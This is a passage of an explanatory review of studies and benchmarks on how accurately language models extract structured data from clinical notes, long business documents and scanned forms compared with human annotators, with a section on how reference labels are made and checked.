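*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a person on 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. The patients were scanned for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The schema had 185 fields, including 157 that required choosing a category, six for numbers and two for dates. The reports had to stay on local computers, so the researchers used three small models that could run on a single desktop graphics card.

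The best of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, was right in 86.0% of cells on average. Llama 3 8B reached 80.5% and Mistral 7B 78.9%. A human research assistant reached 98.4% against expert-checked reference labels. The best model got about 26 cells wrong per report, and the assistant about three.

| Type of field | Accuracy of gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|
| Dates | 97.3% |
| Numbers | 92.7% |
| Text | 80.0% |
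| Categories | 77.3% |

These figures are not quite consistent. With so many categorical fields, they should average about 78%, not the reported 86.0%, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The ranking is still plausible, because dates and numbers can usually be copied, whereas the categories required the model to interpret negation and match synonyms to a fixed vocabulary. Some of the errors in text fields may be harmless, because a synonym of the reference answer counted as wrong.

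The average also hides a few reports on which gpt-oss-20b scored below 65%. Some of these had an unusual layout, and others contained many negated or conditional findings, so the same kind of error recurred across fields.

Li and colleagues then tried a prompt that named the seven most important fields. Accuracy rose from 87.0% with the general prompt to 88.8%, a small gain given that individual reports varied by more than six points around the mean. They conclude that the errors come from the models' limitations and not from gaps in the instructions, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Nothing suggests that the new prompt explained how to choose a value for each field, and the schema came from the header row of a spreadsheet. In the work on violent deaths described earlier, full guidance of that kind sometimes helped a great deal.

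### Lung-disease notes

One of the same models did much better on another task. Chen, Maddali and colleagues asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions, one at a time, about each clinic note from 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. On this task gpt-oss-20b was right 97.0% of the time. The larger gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate, at 97.5%. Three specialists averaged 96.2%, and the accuracy of seven of the 12 models was not statistically significantly different from theirs.

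The specialists had an advantage because the reference labels were their own consensus. The models also had an advantage, because a physician had revised the prompts until GPT-4o answered every question correctly on ten practice notes. The final prompt for the first question listed seven findings that count as lung disease and four situations that should be answered "no".

When the researchers asked for one of seven disease categories instead of a yes or no, accuracy fell to 88.0% for gpt-oss-20b and 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b. They hadn't refined this prompt in the same way, which may also have contributed to the drop. The 88.0% is close to what the smaller model achieved on the endometriosis reports. The form of the question and the quality of the rules may account for much of the gap between the two studies, though the studies also used different records and a different number of fields per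 prompt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 95.5%, and missed more of the true "yes" answers. All the commercial models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's best models perform.

### Injecting drug use in discharge summaries

Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) describe errors in more detail in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*. They ran eight local models on 859 discharge summaries from a hospital in Sydney, and one of the researchers labelled every summary by hand. The table gives results for the best model overall, Llama 3.3. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true cases that it found.

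| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any injecting drug use | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Current injecting | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Past injecting | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Heroin | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Methamphetamine | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Benzodiazepines | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Prescription opioids | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The model was nearly perfect with heroin and methamphetamine, which have distinctive names and no common medical use. For prescription opioids, it answered "yes" about 41 times and was right 11 times. In 27 cases it mistook pain treatment for misuse. It made 24 similar errors with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

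The other main difficulty was time, as the model often overlooked words such as "previous" and "former". It also wrongly marked 71 patients as currently injecting, though according to Goodman‐Meza and colleagues none of their summaries explicitly mentioned current use. These errors were misreadings if the summary described past injecting, but the model invented the value if the summary didn't indicate when the patient had injected or didn't mention injecting at all. The published analysis doesn't separate these cases.

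At least some of the model's answers contradicted each other. The published rates imply that it marked about 160 patients as current injectors but only about 120 as ever having injected.

The low recall for injecting in general comes from 27 omissions, 17 of past use and 10 of current use. The wording in these summaries was often subtle or indirect. The model found 88% of patients under 52 who injected drugs, but only 54% of those aged 52 or over.

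### How often errors are misreadings

Invented details seem to be a minority of errors in most studies that count them separately. Kim and colleagues classed 9% of the errors found in human review of the stroke records as true hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled a field that should have been blank in only 21 of 864 checks on synthetic breast cancer reports.

Omissions can outnumber inventions and misreadings. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Reviewers found no inventions or misreadings in either model's long answers, but they counted 68 omissions for Gemini and 67 for GPT-5. They counted omissions against experts' answers, which may have included details that another expert would have left out. Research papers are also more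 carefully written than most case records.

Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, found a similar pattern when Gemini 2.0 Flash was used to copy out the passage describing the offence from Slovak criminal judgments. In a sample of 100 answers, 97 were at least 95% identical to the source, and none fell below 80%. The model failed on 12% of another 200 judgments, which the researchers chose for their difficulty, nearly always by reporting that it had found no such passage. The prompt described how these passages usually begin and end, and the model rejected those that began or ended differently. Copying leaves little room for misinterpretation, so a schema that requires interpretation would probably produce more misreadings.

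The split was more even for radiation oncology notes. The model in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* matched the hospital's routine data in 83.8% of test cells and gave a conflicting specific value in 8.6%, about half of the mismatches. Not all of the mismatches were the model's errors, since a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong.

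The proportions depend on the schema and the records as well as the model. In Sydney, 83% of patients had no documented history of injecting, so a false "yes" was possible for most patients.

### Whether people and models fail on different fields

Li and colleagues argue that people and models have complementary weaknesses. In their study, the research assistant rarely misunderstood a clinical finding but made clerical errors, such as entering a three-dimensional measurement in one field instead of splitting it across three. The model did well on dates and numbers but poorly on fields that needed interpretation. They therefore propose having software check the dates and numbers while people concentrate on the rest.

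The evidence for this division is thin. The model also failed to split some measurements, an error that was supposed to be typical of people. Li and colleagues describe the model's accuracy on dates and numbers as "near-human", rather than better than human. The study had only one assistant, whose habits may not be typical.

Other research suggests that people and models often find the same things difficult. In the lung-disease study, both did best on whether the patient had sarcoidosis, a disease that doctors usually confirm with a biopsy and record plainly. The hardest question for the models was whether breathing symptoms had got worse, with accuracy generally between 80% and 90%. The specialists also disagreed more on this question because the notes were contradictory. In the psychiatric summaries, chance-corrected agreement between two human annotators was 0.90 on calendar dates but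 0.47 on vague expressions of time, which were also among the hardest for the models.

There is some evidence for the reverse of Li and colleagues' pattern. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* describes a model trained to extract heart conditions along with their certainty and severity. When its developers examined the three reports with the most apparent errors in certainty and severity, they found that many of these errors were the human annotators' mistakes. One confusing sentence described a left ventricle as "mildly dilated" with "severely decreased function", where "severely" is easily attached to the wrong finding. Three reports are a small sample, but certainty and severity are interpretive fields, which the proposed division would leave to people.

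The type of field is also a poor guide to how difficult it is. The model did best on dates in the endometriosis reports, but questions about time were among its worst in the Sydney summaries. An examination date is printed on the report, whereas an annotator has to work out from the narrative whether somebody still injects drugs. A project that sends fields for human review would do better to choose them by testing the model on each field in the project's own records, and to have two people answer the hardest ones independently.

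## Errors from long documents, large schemas, tables and scans

A misreading usually makes one cell wrong, but long documents and awkward layouts can cause a model to omit whole rows or shift a column of values by one place, even when it interprets every sentence correctly. Suppose a 300-page child-protection file mentions 40 earlier reports and the schema requires the date and outcome of each. If a model lists 25 of them correctly and then stops, the table lacks 15 rows, although nothing in it is misread or invented. The output is still valid JSON, so it passes a format check.

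### Long input and long output

Long records are difficult because the model has to find a few facts among many pages. It can also have trouble with long answers, which it writes token by token while keeping its place in the document, avoiding repetition and maintaining the format for thousands of tokens. Providers also limit the length of an answer, and the software cuts off any answer that reaches the limit.

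Models also have trouble with long answers outside extraction. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that a model asked to write 40 sections might stop after 10, and that no model completed a request for more than 50. *LongWeave* (2025) found that long outputs got worse as the input grew.

*ExtractBench*, which Contextual AI published in February 2026, tests extraction on 35 documents with 12,867 reference values. Six models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) each received a PDF and a schema and had to return everything in one answer. An answer was valid if a program could read it and it matched the schema.

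| Documents | Average pages | Fields | Tokens in a correct answer | Valid answers | Fields right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 883 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 3 | 31 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Company filings | 60 | 369 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

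The credit agreements were the longest documents, at 97 to 218 pages, and had the best results. Both Claude models failed on all of them, which Contextual AI attributes to a 100-page limit on PDFs. The other four models got 81% to 87% of the fields right. The research papers had about as many fields and far fewer pages, but their reference lists made a correct answer nearly 30 times as long as one for a contract. These four models gave valid answers for every contract but in only 7 of 24 attempts on the papers. GPT-5, the most accurate model on the contracts, produced no valid answer for any paper.

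The percentages in the last column exaggerate some of the differences. Each list is scored as one field, so a few errors can make the whole list count as wrong. This is why the sports results, which are mostly lists of athletes, scored so poorly although 90% of the answers were valid.

### Lists that stop early

The other *ExtractBench* appeared in July 2026 and comes from LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract. Zhang and colleagues collected 370 documents with 4,869 pages and ran 14 systems on them. The systems were models that answered in a single call, commercial extraction services, and coding agents, which can write and run programs and return to the document as often as they need. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall for both wrong and missing values.

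| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages | Cost per page, all documents | Cost per page, over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 1.0¢ | 0.24¢ |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 0.21¢ | 0.05¢ |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 27.8¢ | 4.3¢ |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 16.2¢ | 3.4¢ |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 8.1¢ | 7.5¢ |

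On long documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% but a recall of only 26.5%, so it missed about three quarters of the values it should have found. On tables of more than a thousand rows, it scored 1.5. The coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, did much better on long documents, though there were only 20 such documents and some were synthetic.

LlamaIndex's own product ranks first in its benchmark, ExtractBench. In *Introducing ExtractBench*, the company writes that it trusted no extractor's output on its own, "ours included", which suggests that its product helped to draft the reference values. In *LongArray-Extract*, Reyhan, Bajor and Hao (2026) tested 11 systems on 45 PDFs for Extend, a competitor. Extend's product came first with 99.2%, and two LlamaIndex products scored 47.2% and 34.7%. In LlamaIndex's benchmark, Extend's product scored 51.3 on long documents. Another competitor,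 Reducto, commissioned micro1's *LongExtractionBench*, in which Reducto's product came first.

The rankings are therefore a poor guide to which product to buy. In all three tests, though, models called directly tended to return correct rows but leave many out. In Extend's test, most systems did about equally well up to roughly 200 rows. Beyond that, models dropped the end of a list, returned scattered records from the middle of the document, or closed the list before it was complete.

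The documents in micro1's test were much longer, averaging 358 pages and about 88,700 values. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each finished only about half of the 225 documents. The limit on answer length cut Claude off 67 times and Gemini 66 times. GPT-5.5 never hit that limit, although 27 documents were too large for it to read. On the documents it finished, its precision was 95.8% but its recall was 52.7%, so it left out nearly half of the values. These omissions are more dangerous for anyone who uses the table than cut-off answers are, because a cut-off answer is invalid JSON and causes an error message, whereas a list that ends neatly after half the rows looks finished.

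### Schemas with hundreds of fields

None of the six models in Contextual AI's benchmark gave a valid answer for any of the seven company filings, which had a schema of 369 fields. Contextual AI concludes that the number of fields is the main predictor of failure, but the way the attempts failed makes this less certain. Of the 42 attempts (one per model for each filing), 19 returned nothing and 20 had an extra comma before a closing bracket, which strict software rejects. A short program could have removed the comma, but nobody scored the values in those answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how many values the models had found.

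It is also unclear how answer length affects results for the filings, because the benchmark gives the average correct answer as 24,418 tokens in one place and about 3,000 tokens per filing in another. The comparison between contracts and research papers is better evidence that long answers cause failures, since both counts show a large difference in answer length between those two groups.

When Contextual AI repeated the experiment with the providers' versions of constrained decoding, which should prevent stray commas, the share of valid answers fell from 51% to 37%. These services accept only some schemas, and all of them rejected the résumé schema, which had worked in 26 of 42 attempts when it was part of the prompt. On the research papers, though, GPT-5.2 got 51.0% of fields right with constrained decoding, up from 6.2%. Developers therefore have to test whether a service accepts their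 schema and whether the constraint helps.

Some newer systems can handle far larger schemas. LlamaIndex's benchmark includes 35 documents with more than 150 fields each, 18 of them tax returns with more than 1,300. Codex scored 90.3 on these 35 documents, and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model called directly, scored 87.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of them, even those with 152 fields. Claude Code scored 10.9, and its failure on the tax returns probably explains why it did worse on medium-length documents than on long ones. Many optional fields on tax returns are blank, and the benchmark counts correct nulls as right, so a schema of 1,300 fields may require far fewer than 1,300 values.

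### Tables and repeated facts

A number in a table means little without its row and column headings. Zhang and colleagues describe how a system can read each value correctly and still assemble the table wrongly. If one heading spans several columns, values may end up under the wrong heading. A table that continues on the next page may lose its second half, and a cell containing a name, address and phone number may be returned as a single piece of text.

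GPT-5.4 Nano made several errors on a page listing three claims from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance for people on low incomes. It entered the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the patient's name, recorded an approved claim as denied, and gave the second claim the first one's amount, $716 instead of $696. All of these wrong values were on the page, so a program that searches for a supporting quotation would have accepted them.

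A model may also extract the wrong number of rows from a table. It may split a medication entry that runs across a page break into two drugs, merge two short entries into one, or list a drug twice because the table appears in two notes. These errors matter most when someone counts the rows, for instance to find patients who take five or more drugs.

When the schema allows only one value and the document contains several candidates, the model can pick the wrong one. For example, a long case file may give a different address for the same family every year. In LlamaIndex's benchmark, this was a smaller problem than writing long lists. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 on documents where it had to find a few facts among many pages, the same as on short documents in general. However, the descriptions in that benchmark specify where to look and which similar values to avoid, and many codebooks are less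 thorough.

### Scanned pages

Old case files are often available only as scans. Many systems convert the image to text with optical character recognition (OCR) and then give the text to a language model. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) measured how OCR errors affect the extracted fields, using five small open-weight models and three OCR programs. On 347 receipts, Qwen2.5-7B found the requested fields more than 99% of the time with both clean text and the output of the best OCR program, but the share of values that were exactly right fell from 68.7% with clean text to 57.4% with the OCR output.

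A language model can make an OCR error harder to notice. The date on one receipt was 7/6/2016, which the OCR program read as "7/0z018". A reader would recognize that as an error, but the language model returned 7/02/2018, an ordinary date in the wrong year. On another receipt, the OCR program moved the prices up by one item, so each item was followed by the next item's price, and the last item was followed by the total. The model used the shifted order and got three of the four prices wrong.

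Many newer models can read an image directly, without a separate program first converting it to text. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on forms from a Texas health system, filled in by hand by staff, parents and teachers. GPT-5.4-mini correctly extracted 88.0% of the scores from memory and thinking tests when it was given the image, but only 27.8% when it was given text from the OCR program Tesseract. For questionnaires about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the figures were 97.5% and 67.1%. This is probably partly because a circle around a number isn't text, so it is lost in the conversion.

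The researchers also looked for the cause of each remaining error. Of the 260 errors in the memory and thinking tests, 90 were clearly written numbers that the model misread, and 36 were numbers it invented. Another 81 came from ambiguous clock drawings, which patients make as part of one test. If both hands are the same length and point to 12 and 4, the time could be 12:20 or 4:00, so the model's answer was sometimes as plausible as the reference label. Of the 497 errors in the ADHD questionnaires, the largest group was 119 from poor scans. Another 86 were marks the model invented, and 23 were values it read from the wrong row.

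Models that read images can also invent passages of text, whereas older OCR programs mostly swap, drop or add characters. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) analyses such inventions in historical Uruguayan documents. It points out that human-rights archives use digitised files to reconstruct events, so a transcription error can damage the evidence.

### From business documents to case files

Most of the documents in these benchmarks are commercial or financial, such as invoices, tax forms and lists of investments. The limits on long answers should carry over to case files because they don't depend on the subject. Eight of the 45 PDFs in Extend's test are legal pleadings, and twelve list adverse events, with up to 1,283 events in one document. Extracting every medication, hospital visit or earlier report from a long case file is the same kind of task.

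Most case-record schemas have one value per field, so the output is fairly short even if the file is long. This makes them more like the contracts than the research papers. Three small models filled the 185-field endometriosis schema described earlier, although they made many errors.

Accuracy on contracts is a worse guide to accuracy on case records. A contract usually states its parties and amounts explicitly, because people may have to enforce it. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) explains that patient records serve care and billing, so they may describe what researchers need inconsistently or only imply it. A case file also contains notes by different people, and later notes copy, correct and contradict earlier ones, so a model has to do more than find the right page.

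There is some encouraging evidence for files made of many notes. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches a patient's notes for relevant passages before a local model fills in the fields. They report high accuracy against expert labels, and the system exposed several errors in those labels.

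The newest large models in the long-document tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The row counts at which models fail have probably changed since those tests, so a project should test its own model on a few of its longest files to find the limit.

### Remedies and their costs

A project can split a large schema into groups of fields and run the model once per group. This keeps each answer short, but the model has to read the record again for each group. Caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed, makes this cheaper. In July 2026, a million tokens of input to GPT-5.5 cost $5, or $0.50 from the cache. At those prices, reading a record ten times costs 1.9 times as much as reading it once. Separate runs can also contradict each other, so related fields belong in the same group. For instance, one run might record a patient as a non-smoker while another records the number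 of cigarettes the patient smokes per day.

Splitting the record works better for long lists. *Trallie* (2026), a research tool, divides a document into overlapping pieces, extracts data from each and has a model merge the results. The overlap helps keep entries that cross a boundary intact, but it produces duplicates, which the merging step has to remove without discarding a real event that resembles another. A piece may also lack context from elsewhere in the document, such as the heading that identifies a paragraph as family history.

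Splitting a document also gives the model more opportunities to invent a value. Suppose the record doesn't state a fact, and the model has a 2% chance of inventing it each time it reads a piece. With 20 pieces and independent errors, the chance of at least one invention is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A merging rule that accepts any value over null would put all of these inventions in the table. Requiring two pieces to agree would remove most of them, but would also remove true facts that appear in only one piece.

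Some systems send the model only the parts of a document that a search finds relevant. This saves money, but the model can't use a passage that the search missed. In *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025), these systems scored 10 to 17 points lower on long documents than on short ones. One likely reason is that the evidence for a single cell can be spread over distant passages. This would especially affect questions about change, such as whether a patient's symptoms have worsened over a year.

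Coding agents can split long documents themselves and return to pages they have missed. In LlamaIndex's benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7 when called directly and 93.6 as part of Codex, at about four times the cost per page. Agents are especially expensive for short records because each record takes many steps. On documents of up to ten pages, Codex cost 35.8¢ per page, compared with 1.2¢ for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For 10,000 records of three pages each, that would be about $10,700 instead of $360. On documents of more than 50 pages, both agents in the benchmark cost less per page than LlamaIndex's top product but were less accurate.

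Hsu and colleagues ran two models on every scanned page of the memory and thinking tests and sent a page to a person if the models disagreed on anything. The models agreed on 63.8% of pages, and on those pages 97.5% of the scores were right. The reduction in human review was smaller for the test forms, because a fifth of the pages were other documents with no scores to extract, and the models nearly always agreed on those. The models agreed on about 57% of the test form pages, and on only 37% of pages for one common test, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment.

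## How human reference labels are made, and how often they are wrong

The quality of reference labels depends on how people make them, and mistakes in the labels can raise or lower a model's score.

### From codebook to answer key

Suppose an agency wants to test a model on its child-protection records. Its staff first write a codebook, then have two people try it on 20 or 30 records to find gaps in the rules. If one annotator counts a grandmother as a caregiver and the other doesn't, the agency has to add a rule, and the annotators have to redo any records they labelled without it.

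Next, the agency draws test records at random from the files the model will actually process. Leaving out awkward files makes the result less general. Neuse and colleagues, who rebuilt part of a bowel disease database, removed everyone above the 80th or below the 20th percentile, apparently by amount of documentation, and then picked 38 test patients at random. We can therefore learn little from their results about patients with the longest charts, where models tend to leave things out.

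At least two people label every record without seeing each other's answers. If only one person labels a record, a mistake looks like any other value, so nobody has a reason to check it. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that a single person extracting data from journal articles makes errors about 30% of the time, regardless of experience. That estimate counts any small discrepancy as an error, but case files may lead to more errors than journal articles because most are less well organised.

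The researchers measure agreement between the annotators, usually with a chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which depends on how common each answer is. They need to do this before the annotators discuss their answers, because afterwards the labels no longer show who disagreed about what. Then a third person adjudicates the disagreements, or the annotators resolve them together. Sometimes the record supports both answers, and the adjudicator can mark both as acceptable.

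The test records must stay separate from the records that developers use to write prompts. A developer who revises a prompt until it works on 50 records will get a high score on those 50, even if the revisions don't help with any others. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, researchers wrote prompts using the first 90 prostate cancer patients and tested them on the next 10. Accuracy was almost the same in both groups (83.6% and 83.8%), so there is no sign that the prompts were tailored to the first group. Records should be split by patient or family, not by document, because notes about the same person often contain copied text.

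### How often two annotators match

In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had two people label the same reports on breast, kidney and bone marrow samples and on prostate scans. Most annotators were medical students whom senior doctors had trained for the task.

| Reports | Number tested | Fields on which the annotators matched | Reports on which they matched in every field |
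|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 294 | 97.3% | 75.5% |
| Kidney | 72 | 94.0% | 83.3% |
| Prostate | 130 | 93.3% | 83.1% |
| Bone marrow | 218 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

The breast reports have the highest agreement by field and the lowest by report. Their schema has more values to fill in, including a diagnosis for each side of the body and up to four cancer types per side, so a mismatch somewhere in the report is more likely. If two annotators match on 97.3% of fields and their mismatches are independent, they will match on every field in only 76% of ten-field reports. A study that measures agreement by field will therefore report a much higher figure than one that measures it by whole record, even if the annotators are equally good.

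The researchers reviewed the disagreements and attributed 48.7% to human error and 39.4% to ambiguity in the reports. Annotators of breast reports often overlooked a lymph node sample in a long list of specimens, and annotators of kidney reports confused left and right. More care could have prevented these errors, but even careful annotators would probably have disagreed about the ambiguous reports.

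Liu and colleagues used the first annotator's labels as the reference without adjudicating disagreements, so when the first annotator made a mistake, a correct label from the second counted as an error. The 75.5% for breast reports therefore measures how often the two annotators agreed, and the second annotator's true accuracy was probably higher.

After further training on labelled reports from each dataset, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, matched the reference on every field in 91.5% of breast reports. It also beat the second annotator on the other three datasets. The training may explain some of this lead, since it can teach a model an annotator's habits along with the task. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 had no such training and still beat the second annotator on three of the four datasets.

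### Error rates in human data

The largest collection of human error rates is *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which covers 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. For people extracting data from medical records, the error rate ranged from 0.7% to 27.8% of fields, with a pooled estimate of 6.57%. (Liu and colleagues cite the same review but give the top of the range as 20.8%.) Some of the spread comes from differences in how researchers count errors, which can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

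By comparison, the pooled error rate was 0.29% when one person typed data from a completed form into a computer. The rate for record extraction is more than 20 times as high, which suggests that most extraction errors arise when people search and interpret the record rather than when they type.

Many human errors are omissions. The radiation oncology researchers looked into 24 patients whose baseline assessment of how well they were coping with daily life had no date in the hospital's database. In 23 of the 24 cases, the assessment was in the notes, but whoever filled in the form had left the date out. A medical physicist also checked the data for the ten test patients and found that roughly 7.5% of the routine values were wrong. Diagnosis dates were among the most common corrections, partly because the notes often contained several dates or only a month and year.

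In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, manual reviewers of eye surgery charts were right 88.67% of the time on simple items such as surgery dates, but only 78.92% on harder ones such as complications after surgery. When the study's AI tool and the reviewers disagreed about complications, the tool had found something the reviewers had overlooked in 77.78% of cases. Reviewers were especially likely to miss complications in patients who had many visits after surgery.

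Human coders can also miss posts when they record long political careers. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with a well-known database of Chinese officials, which trained research assistants had compiled mainly from profiles in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. The models read the profiles of 197 officials of three ranks and listed every post with its dates. The leading models recovered 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true career events than the human coders had, with only modest changes in precision.

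Part of that gap may have other causes. If the profiles have grown since the assistants used them, the models had more text. The reference also came partly from the models, because the researchers pooled all the events that either the assistants or a model had listed, then had a language model check each one against the sources. Two research assistants audited 500 of these checks and reached 94% agreement, so the checks were probably good, but an event that everybody missed never entered the pool. Recall in this study is therefore the share of known events that were found, and the share of all events in an official's career would be lower for both people and models.

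### When annotators see the model's answer first

Annotators who make reference labels by correcting the model's output risk anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The method is tempting because correcting a completed row sounds easier than filling in an empty one.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on how a model's suggestions affect human labels. In the main part, people chose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations held in New York about health and Covid vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions and a control group didn't.

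| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the annotators' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The range in the first row covers three ways of displaying the suggestions, and the F1 of 0.79 is for suggestions shown as text. GPT-4's labels stayed the same, so its score rose only because the reference labels changed. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. The control group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who had seen the suggestions applied it to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

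These themes are subjective, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. The annotators were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, but Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar effect in four policy experts who assigned topics to interview transcripts. The model's precision was 44.0% against labels the experts made alone and 71.4% against labels they made after seeing its suggestions. However, the experts worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

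People miss errors even in tables of facts, which leave less room for opinion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong cell, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the written rules, such as those on which emissions to count.

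The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't separate anchoring from the difficulty of the rules. The results suggest that human review is weakest where the answer depends on the codebook, which is also where models make many of their misreadings. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

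Suggestions can also make people more accurate. Neuse and colleagues had four clinicians extract data on some patients by hand and correct a model's output for others. The clinicians got 68% of cells right by hand and 89% when correcting the model's output. The patients in this test had a median of 279 notes each, and the interface took the clinician straight to the passage behind each value. Such help may be worth the risk of anchoring when the hard part is finding a fact, but not when it is deciding what the fact means. The clinicians couldn't see values that the model had missed, so its omissions were the errors they were least likely to correct.

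One clinician made the reference labels in that study, and their quality is uncertain. The researchers compared them with cells on which two other people had independently agreed, and reported an 81% match in one place but a match in every case elsewhere.

A project can use a model to look for human errors without letting the model influence annotators' first answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes labelling texts in several languages for traits of their writers. Annotators saw the model's output only after they had judged the text themselves, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. The review found traits that annotators had overlooked, for example in an Italian comment complaining that something didn't look vegetarian.

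### How a flawed reference changes a model's score

Suppose a person and a model each fill in the same 1,000 cells, with these results.

| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 850 |
| Only the person is wrong | 50 |
| Only the model is wrong | 80 |
| Both give the same wrong value | 20 |

The model is right in 900 of the 1,000 cells, so its true accuracy is 90%. If the person's answers serve as the reference, the model matches in 850 + 20 = 870 cells and scores 87%. That score counts 50 of the model's correct answers as wrong and 20 of its wrong answers as correct.

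If an expert then adjudicates every cell where the person and the model differ, and always decides correctly, the model regains the 50 points it lost. The 20 shared errors stay in the reference because nobody checked them, so the score rises to 92%, which overstates the model's accuracy. Shared errors are a realistic problem because the same passages are often hard for both people and models. To detect them, the expert also has to check a random sample of the cells where the person and the model agree. A sample of 100 would contain two or three shared errors on average.

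A model can lose points for correct answers when the reference data is incomplete. The radiation oncology database had no assessment date for 24 patients. The model supplied a date for each of them, and automatic scoring counted all 24 as wrong. When the researchers checked the notes, they found that 14 of the model's dates were right. The other 10 were wrong, so counting all 24 as correct would also have been a mistake.

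Researchers can also overcorrect a reference. In *Infherno*, Frei, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested six models on medical notes, including ten hospital documents from which the models had to extract every drug the patient was told to take. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.605, which rose to 0.944 when the researchers rescored the models without certain reference entries that all of them had missed. There was reason to doubt these entries, since many of the drugs appeared outside the list of discharge medications and might no longer have applied. But choosing entries to drop from those that every model missed guarantees that the scores will rise. An adjudicator who didn't know the models' answers could have decided which entries belonged in the reference without this bias.

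In another part of the same study, on invented German discharge letters, an error in the reference made each model appear to list one drug too many.

### How many cells to check

Even with perfect reference labels, a small test gives only a rough estimate. If an agency checks 100 cells from 100 different records and finds 95 correct, the model's accuracy on all the agency's records could plausibly be a few points higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For proportions close to 0 or 1, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of cells and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

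(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 95 correct cells out of 100, the Wilson interval is about 89% to 98%. For 950 out of 1,000, it is 93.5% to 96.2%, so checking ten times as many cells makes the interval about a third as wide. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails if all 100 cells are correct, because it gives a range of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval in that case is 96% to 100%.

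These formulas assume that the cells are independent, which isn't true of cells from the same record. A badly scanned page or an unusual layout can cause errors in many fields at once. The 395 values in the radiation oncology test came from only ten patients. If the values were independent, the interval around the 83.8% accuracy would be about 80% to 87%.

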